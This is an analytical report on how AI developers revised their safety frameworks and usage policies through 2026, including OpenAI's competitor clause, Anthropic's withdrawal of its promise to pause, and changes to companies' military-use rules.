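|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed | Passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or is "on track to imminently pass" it |
| What the company may do | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | "lower the Required Safeguards" |
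| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None, though the clause assumes that the increase would be small |
| Minimum level of safeguards | More protective than the rival's | None |
| What it must tell others | Acknowledge the change publicly and share evidence that its safeguards are still better | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

OpenAI's clause is stricter because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. But OpenAI's minimum depends on its least careful competitor. If that competitor's filter blocks 20 of every 100 dangerous requests, lowering OpenAI's from 95 to 21 would still leave it "more protective". Only the limit on overall risk would prevent this, and that limit weakens once a dangerous model is freely available, because any further harm then looks small by comparison.

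The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguards inconvenience legitimate users but achieve little if the same help is available elsewhere. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get. It weakens as more companies rely on it, because each can call its own contribution small while the number of models without safeguards grows. Neither clause requires the company to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own.

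OpenAI announced its competitor clause in the change log and, more plainly, in the post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which listed the clause's conditions. Version 2 also takes competitors into account elsewhere. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other developers. That passage does not require OpenAI to make a public acknowledgment or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally invoking the competitor clause.

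### Whether OpenAI's framework demands anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion about version 2 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. In their scheme, an object can demand or refuse an action, which leaves no way around it, or it can request, encourage, discourage or allow an action, which leaves people free to do otherwise.

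The researchers found that the framework requests evaluations of a few risks but does not require any. It prioritizes three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), which leaves 21 of the 24 risk categories in an MIT repository without priority. They also found that it encourages releasing models with "medium" dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

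Some of these findings are weak evidence of what the revision changed. The 24 categories include subjects such as environmental harm and unfair discrimination, which OpenAI never meant this framework to cover. The beta already let the company release "medium" models, so version 2 did not introduce that permission.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contains some very firm language. High-capability models "must have safeguards", and for "Critical" capabilities OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections. Yet the central finding of Coggins and colleagues is that the framework makes no demands, for two main reasons. One is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The other is that the chief executive, or a designee, appoints the advisory group, can decide without it, and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse such decisions, but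 the framework does not require its approval beforehand.

No company document could pass a test based on the second reason, and neither could a statute, which is also only a text until someone enforces it. Coggins and colleagues also apply it inconsistently. They conclude that the framework *refuses* to let the advisory group block the leadership, but refusal is as strong as demand in their scheme, so a document that can refuse something can also demand something.

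A more useful test, based on the first reason, is whether the document lets anyone skip the step. OpenAI could pass it by requiring the advisory group's approval for every High-capability release and removing the leadership's power to proceed without it. That rule would bind the chief executive while it was in force, but the company could still amend the document. Binding the company requires someone outside it who can enforce the text. The California statute that took effect in January 2026 partly meets this need by requiring large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. Coggins and colleagues wrote before then and did not systematically analyze the framework's regulatory setting.

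*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, describes version 2 as clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, but not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI could fix this by editing the text, without changing who runs the company.

### Thresholds that became harder to check

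Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model has "been used" for this, and compares the pace of progress with "historical rates".

Losing the fixed 2020–2024 baseline mattered more than losing the "2x", which has attracted the most attention but was only an example. Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.6 in 2025, and reached 2.1 in 2026 with a new model's help. That is more than double the 2020–2024 rate, so it would have crossed the old threshold. But the "historical rates" in the new wording could include 2025, and 2.1 is only about 30% faster than that year's rate, an increase the company might not consider substantial.

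Dropping the word "can" changed the most. Under the old wording, Google DeepMind had to treat a model as dangerous once it was able to cause the acceleration. Under the new wording, the threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened, which is too late for an early warning. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this as partly announced, because readers would learn that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become looser.

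xAI replaced a number with a judgment. Its December 2025 framework allowed deployment if a model's dishonesty rate stayed below "1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This was precise but lax, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Still, anyone able to run the test could catch a violation. The June 2026 text has xAI decide whether each risk is "acceptable", after allowing for "a margin of security". The company might apply this more strictly than the old limit, but an outsider can no longer show that a particular model has failed.

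xAI published no account of this revision or of its three earlier ones. In August 2025, for example, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without comment. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which xAI signed.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, also dropped a numerical trigger, but explained the change publicly. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. The July 2026 version of its framework provides for assessments before launch and evaluations afterward. Naver said in a press release that it had replaced the single measure of performance with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

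### Meta's "Do not release"

Meta's two versions are closer than their labels suggest, though the change looks like the most drastic in the table. For a model that reached the "high" risk level, the instruction went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the earlier version, staff also had to reduce the risk to "moderate", and they could plausibly release the model once they had done so. Under the later version, Meta may deploy the model only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that level and has "strong additional evidence" that they can withstand deliberate attacks.

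Zhu classes Meta's edit as a weakening that also contains a strengthening. Staff who want to launch a high-risk model now start from a procedure for launching it rather than a prohibition, but they must meet a higher standard of evidence. Meta's changelog quoted both labels, making this one of the most clearly announced changes in any framework.

A year earlier, in March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of the document with a different text without announcing the change or updating the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. The replacement dropped "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equaled the best existing systems.

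### Updates, councils and review dates

Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. In version 2.0 of its framework, the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", so the company had to revise the argument in response to attacks by its own testers. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lets the company leave an outdated argument in place if it sees no need to revise it.

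Version 3.0 also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Employees and outsiders used to know which bodies had to review a decision. The new phrase would cover a single manager if the company considered that appropriate. Zhu found that the announcement did not fully identify any of the 17 commitments that this revision weakened.

Microsoft made a smaller change. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, the company mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but did not say that reviews would become less frequent. The European code of practice requires an assessment at least once a year. Microsoft adopted this legal minimum as its new standard, although the code did not prevent it from continuing its discussions every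 six months.

### Revisions that strengthened duties

Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments, six weakened ones and 11 new ones in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026. The changelog fully identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones. Meta's 2026 revision strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. These counts give a minor new procedure the same weight as a ban on release, so they do not show whether either framework became stricter overall.

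Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against a model with High cyber capability acting on its own harmful aims before the company uses that model internally on a large scale. A model that can break into computers could do damage inside OpenAI long before any customer uses it, so this requirement covers a risk that safeguards applied only at release would miss.

Zhu lists versions up to July 2026, with xAI's latest dated 30 June and Anthropic's latest, version 3.4, dated 8 July. OpenAI's latest Preparedness Framework was still version 2, but in May 2026 the company added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on input from external experts and on how the company changes the framework. Readers now have to consult both documents to learn what OpenAI promises about outside experts.

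### Which substitutions permit the most

The types of edit below are ranked by how much they let a company do that would have violated the old text. The ranking concerns only the wording, since a company may behave more cautiously than its framework requires.

| Rank | Substitution | Example | What the company may now do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing a risk from scope | OpenAI and persuasion | Release a model however dangerous it is in that respect | Other company policies and the law |
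| 2 | Adding a competitor clause | OpenAI, version 2 | Lower its safeguards for any tracked danger | A rival has to act first, and conditions apply |
| 3 | Replacing a fixed or early trigger with a vague or late one | Google DeepMind on AI research, xAI on dishonesty | Carry on as before until it decides that the threshold has been crossed | The duty itself, once triggered |
| 4 | Replacing a halt with a duty to reduce risk | Anthropic in 2024, Meta in 2026 | Continue with training or deployment that it would have had to stop | It must still bring the risk down |
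| 5 | Making outside involvement discretionary | OpenAI on external access | Check its own work | It must still do the testing |
| 6 | Making updates optional | Google DeepMind on safety cases | Rely on an outdated safety argument | It needed an argument in the first place |
| 7 | Lengthening an interval | Microsoft on reviews | Wait six months longer | The review still takes place |

The third and fourth places are the most debatable. A vague trigger ranks higher because it can stop the whole duty from taking effect, whereas a company that no longer has to halt must still do something about the danger. Changes of the same type also differ in size. Anthropic removed some insiders from the potential thieves covered by one security standard, which is a much smaller change of scope than dropping persuasion.

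The only direct change from "will" to "may" ranks near the bottom because it affected only updates to a document. The same change to Meta's promise that it "will not release" a high-risk model would have ranked near the top.

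## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model if the company lacked the security the model needed. Under the new one, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

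### From "we will pause training" to "we will delay"

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy's promise that "we will pause training" until ASL-3 security was in place did not mention competitors.

A competitor clause, in a footnote elsewhere in the policy, allowed exceptions to the promise to pause. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and the 2024 revision extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise was therefore firmly worded but never unconditional, and it had become easier to set aside well before Anthropic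 withdrew it in 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes two duties to delay, both in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
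- **Everyone is careful.** If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Training pauses until the security is in place | Training continues |
| What competitors can change | A careless rival may release Anthropic from the duty | The duty arises only if rivals are far behind or all well protected |
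| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | The pause stands | There is no duty to delay |
| What ends the duty | Adequate security | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the second case, matching the competitors |

The third row, where evidence is lacking, matters most because it will often apply. Companies usually know little about their rivals' unreleased models.

### When the duty to delay could apply

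Anthropic judges every condition itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer also interprets the policy. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

To show that it is ahead, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no other company will catch up soon. A competitor whose public model is a year behind may have a much better one in-house, and doubt about a single competitor is enough to keep the duty to delay from arising. Starting a delay takes clear evidence, but the delay can end once Anthropic no longer *believes* that it has a significant lead. A credible rumor about a competitor could therefore end it, even if the rumor later proved false and Anthropic's safeguards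 were still inadequate.

The other duty depends on the word "all". If three of four leading competitors publish convincing safety arguments and the fourth publishes nothing, Anthropic has no strong evidence about the fourth, so it does not have to delay.

That leaves out a close race in which at least one company's safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic's staff seem to expect such a race. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 and was giving his own views. If he is right about those companies, the duties to delay will rarely apply.

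Where version 3.0's commitments apply, they are stricter than the old rule. The training pause in version 2.2 depended only on security against theft. Under version 3.0, a company with a clear lead has to argue that catastrophic risk in general is contained, including the risks of misuse and of a model acting on harmful aims of its own.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 has a table with two responses to each dangerous capability. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what every frontier developer "should" do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

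Security against hostile states moved from one kind of statement to the other. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. In version 3.0, roughly equivalent protection appears only as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plans for this capability are to:

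- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats
- test systematically for harmful aims in its models
- become better at finding holes in its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs combined
- publish the results, subject to outside review

These plans mostly use "will", the strongest wording for an obligation. But they require Anthropic to do work and keep records, whereas the old text required a level of protection. Anthropic could carry out every plan and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

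Version 3.0 reduces what Anthropic had promised for more capable models but, as GovAI points out, does not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

One of those promises was close to taking effect. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from any harmful aims the model might have to acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version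 3.0 removed the threshold, and with it the requirement to show that the risk was acceptable. The public still had some of the analysis, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised separately.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Including internal models is a gain, since an AI system that does research inside a company could cause harm without ever being sold.

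The reports also make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without saying so. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must approve the report. The old competitor clause did not mention their approval.

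Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model *and* the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. For other reports, Anthropic will "work toward" outside review.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic has to maintain the Roadmap and report on its progress, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company has failed to meet it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

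Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good. He relies on outsiders to read them and on comparison between companies to create pressure. GovAI welcomes both documents but notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### The argument for dropping the pause

Karnofsky has worked on such policies since 2023, when he helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea. He maintains that a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals. They were supposed to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that governments could later require, and spread agreement about the risks.

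He thinks Anthropic's policy succeeded at this when its targets were hard but reachable. The ASL-3 promise got many departments to work together on blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and he believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. The results for security were mixed. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes a model harder to steal, but he worries that they neglected many duller improvements.

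Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing the next level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

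Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have achieved much. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where stopping would look like raising a false alarm. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that during such a pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm might someday be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance.

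His account of the pressure is strong evidence, because he works at Anthropic and the account reflects poorly on the company. But it also supports remedies other than dropping the promise. The pressure arose because the company that stood to lose from a pause also decided whether one was required. Anthropic could have given that decision to an outside body and remained bound to pause if that body found it necessary. This would not have answered the objection that a lone pause is futile, but it would have addressed the distorted assessments. Version 3.0 leaves the decision with Anthropic and keeps some of the old incentive, since a company that finds it has a clear lead has to delay.

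### Promise or plan?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later changed their minds. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and invoke the competitor clause when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even if it kept the promise.

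Williams and Freund also expect the revision to cause harm, because many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They fear that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Risk Reports or Roadmaps. They suggest that Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

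They disagree with Karnofsky about how a pause would affect everyone else. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have prompted collective action, whereas a report that admits unacceptable risk and justifies a release anyway will not. Neither side cites a case of a leading developer pausing under such a policy, so both views are forecasts.

For critics, the main issue is trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic, but he sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

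Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that he had thought of the first version as a draft to improve. He regrets that people came to treat it as "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The text of version 2.2 supports part of each position. "We will pause training" is a promise, whereas "we intend to pause" would have described a plan. But Anthropic never promised to keep that sentence in the policy. The same document lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approve them, so Anthropic did not breach the policy by rewriting it. The critics have a stronger argument about reliance. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it would pause gained little from the promise, since the company could cancel it before having to keep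 it. GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

The same disagreement extends to whether a company may weaken a commitment if it does so openly. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against loosening. But a commitment is useful mainly because it still holds when its author has found reasons to abandon it, and some of those reasons will look good at the time. Openness gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to respond, but it doesn't help those who have already acted on the old promise.

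Anthropic openly explained the main change in the introduction to version 3.0, but the details were harder to follow. It published redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but its policy page lists none for 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post. GovAI found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks.

The Seoul promise to stop also still applies to Anthropic, and it has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 does not mention them. The argument that a company may revise its own policy is weaker here, because the Seoul text does not clearly let companies drop a commitment.

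### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | Mixed |
| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust may request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Stricter |
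| 3.3, 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no duty to delay applies. "Consider" is on the third rung, so Anthropic would comply if it discussed a pause and decided against it, although the statement sounds like a partial return to the old promise. Anthropic presented the sentence as a clarification, which is accurate, since nothing had ever stopped it from pausing voluntarily.

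One part of the weapons threshold became harder for a model to meet, and another became easier. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, the AI had to be able to "functionally substitute for" scarce experts, but the weapons needed only the potential for harm comparable to COVID-19. A model that gives skilled teams useful advice without replacing a scarce expert might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

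In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the final, unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a minimally redacted version. Anthropic announced the change, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The narrower access still matters because Anthropic had described employees who have the full text as a check on misleading redactions.

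Anthropic described version 3.1 in two slightly different ways. On its policy page, it wrote that neither update would "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the changelog inside the document, it said much the same but added that the new research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

### How "expect" made a trigger stricter

The threshold for automated AI research has had four wordings in little more than a year.

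| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | "Observed or projected" progress in one year equal to two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, on a trend that "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
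| 3.4 | The rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate observed without such help, on a trend that "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a second route, for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The route in the table also requires that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the doubling.

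Because AI progress compounds, Anthropic defines a "double" rate as two years' progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold a year on some measure of effective computing power, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The July edit made the threshold harder to reach, although Anthropic's reasoning for it was sound. If progress once ran at ninefold a year without AI's help and would by now have slowed to threefold, but AI tools have kept it at ninefold, it meets the rate test in version 3.1. Ninefold growth counts as double the threefold rate because it equals two threefold gains in a year (3 × 3 = 9). Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the old ninefold rate, which would take 81-fold growth a year. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, not progress that AI was only keeping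 steady.

The word "expect" works the other way, and it proved decisive in November 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed an S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to American regulators and investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of one paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.
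- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended filing also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models and how fast it was progressing overall.

Anthropic added that it had not relied on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. If the policy had required Anthropic to *observe* the doubling, the threshold would not have been met, by Anthropic's own account.

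A doubling would be observed late, because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can measure the model's performance. The measurements were also very close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to a private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. If the trigger counted only observed acceleration, a company could wait until that figure reached 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the November determination, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

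A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted material, including forecasts for future models, because the information could speed up other developers. The word "expect" allowed an earlier warning, but the public has to take much of the basis for that warning on trust.

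The warning also has lighter consequences than it once did. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security before it trained or deployed a model that reached the corresponding threshold. Under version 3.4, meeting the new threshold calls for the research projects, logs, tests and reports in the company's plans. The two thresholds use different baselines, so the November forecast might not have met the old one. If it had, Karnofsky's assessment implies a pause or something close to it.

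Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding of danger no longer forced it to stop. The November determination fits that prediction, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before its measurements required it to. But this is weak confirmation, because METR had just published its doubts, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a known risk.

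The determination probably does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The duty that applies when Anthropic is ahead covers models it will "imminently develop", so an expected model could count. But the duty applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself, and as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. A company that tells investors this would have trouble showing that its rivals are far behind. In the November amendment, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

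## Company limits on military use, from "will not" to "any lawful use"

Whether a military may use a company's models depends mainly on the company's published principles, usage policy and contracts, not on its safety framework. Google and OpenAI each removed a ban on military applications from one of these documents, and in early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to permit any lawful use.

### Two bans that disappeared

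In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would "not pursue". The list included weapons and other technologies made mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Google also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and any technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The list still allowed some military work, so Google could have sold an army software for scheduling truck repairs, but not for guiding a missile.

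Google removed these promises on 4 February 2025, citing a need to support the national security of democracies, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In its revised *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align AI with user goals, social responsibility and the same principles of international law and human rights.

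Google had already promised in the earlier text that its technologies would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", and had also listed things it "will not design or deploy". The revision kept a softer version of the general promise of oversight and deleted the specific bans.

A critic could prove a violation of the old text by showing that Google had designed a weapon, but would now have to show that the weapon's oversight was not appropriate. That oversight also has to serve "user goals", which for an air force may include hitting its targets. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because a product built for an unlawful purpose would still be hard to reconcile with the text, although Google no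 longer rules out any application in advance.

OpenAI had made a similar edit a year earlier. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), its usage policy until 10 January 2024 banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including weapons development and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of such harm.

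The edit changed the ban from one that depended mostly on who the customer was to one that depends on what the customer does. Suppose an army uses ChatGPT to process orders for spare parts. The old policy appears to forbid this, though OpenAI could have argued that paperwork doesn't carry a high risk of physical harm. The new policy allows it. If the army instead uses the model to sort intercepted messages for an officer who is choosing targets, the old policy clearly forbids it, but it is arguable whether the new one does. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the edit might let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not involve weapons, narrowly defined. The new text is stricter in one respect, because it covers using weapons as well as developing them.

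OpenAI wrote in its changelog that the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The changelog did not mention that the military ban was gone. A spokesperson later told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It is unclear how much the old ban had restrained anyone, since The Intercept had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

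### Why Anthropic refused "any lawful use"

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for these agencies were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the negotiations.

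In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

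Anthropic refused on 26 February. A contract for "any lawful use" permits anything that no law forbids. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law left gaps in both areas. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them.

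The two sides also disagreed about the qualifier "as appropriate". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger TheZvi that relies partly on private sources, reports that the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw the phrase as a way out of the restriction. If the Department decided that an off switch was inappropriate because an enemy might get hold of it, the clause would not require one. By the end, according to the post, the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, which would make purchased records, rather than weapons, the main obstacle.

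The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Its spokesman told The Washington Times (2026) that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration, argued that a company embedded in military systems could not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

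A restriction that both sides accept in advance is not a veto over particular operations, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to a restriction if officials called the company in real time to ask. This supports the complaint, because a commander who has to call a supplier during an attack faces something close to a veto. The offer would have allowed more flexibility than the contract did, but a fixed list of exceptions would have avoided the problem.

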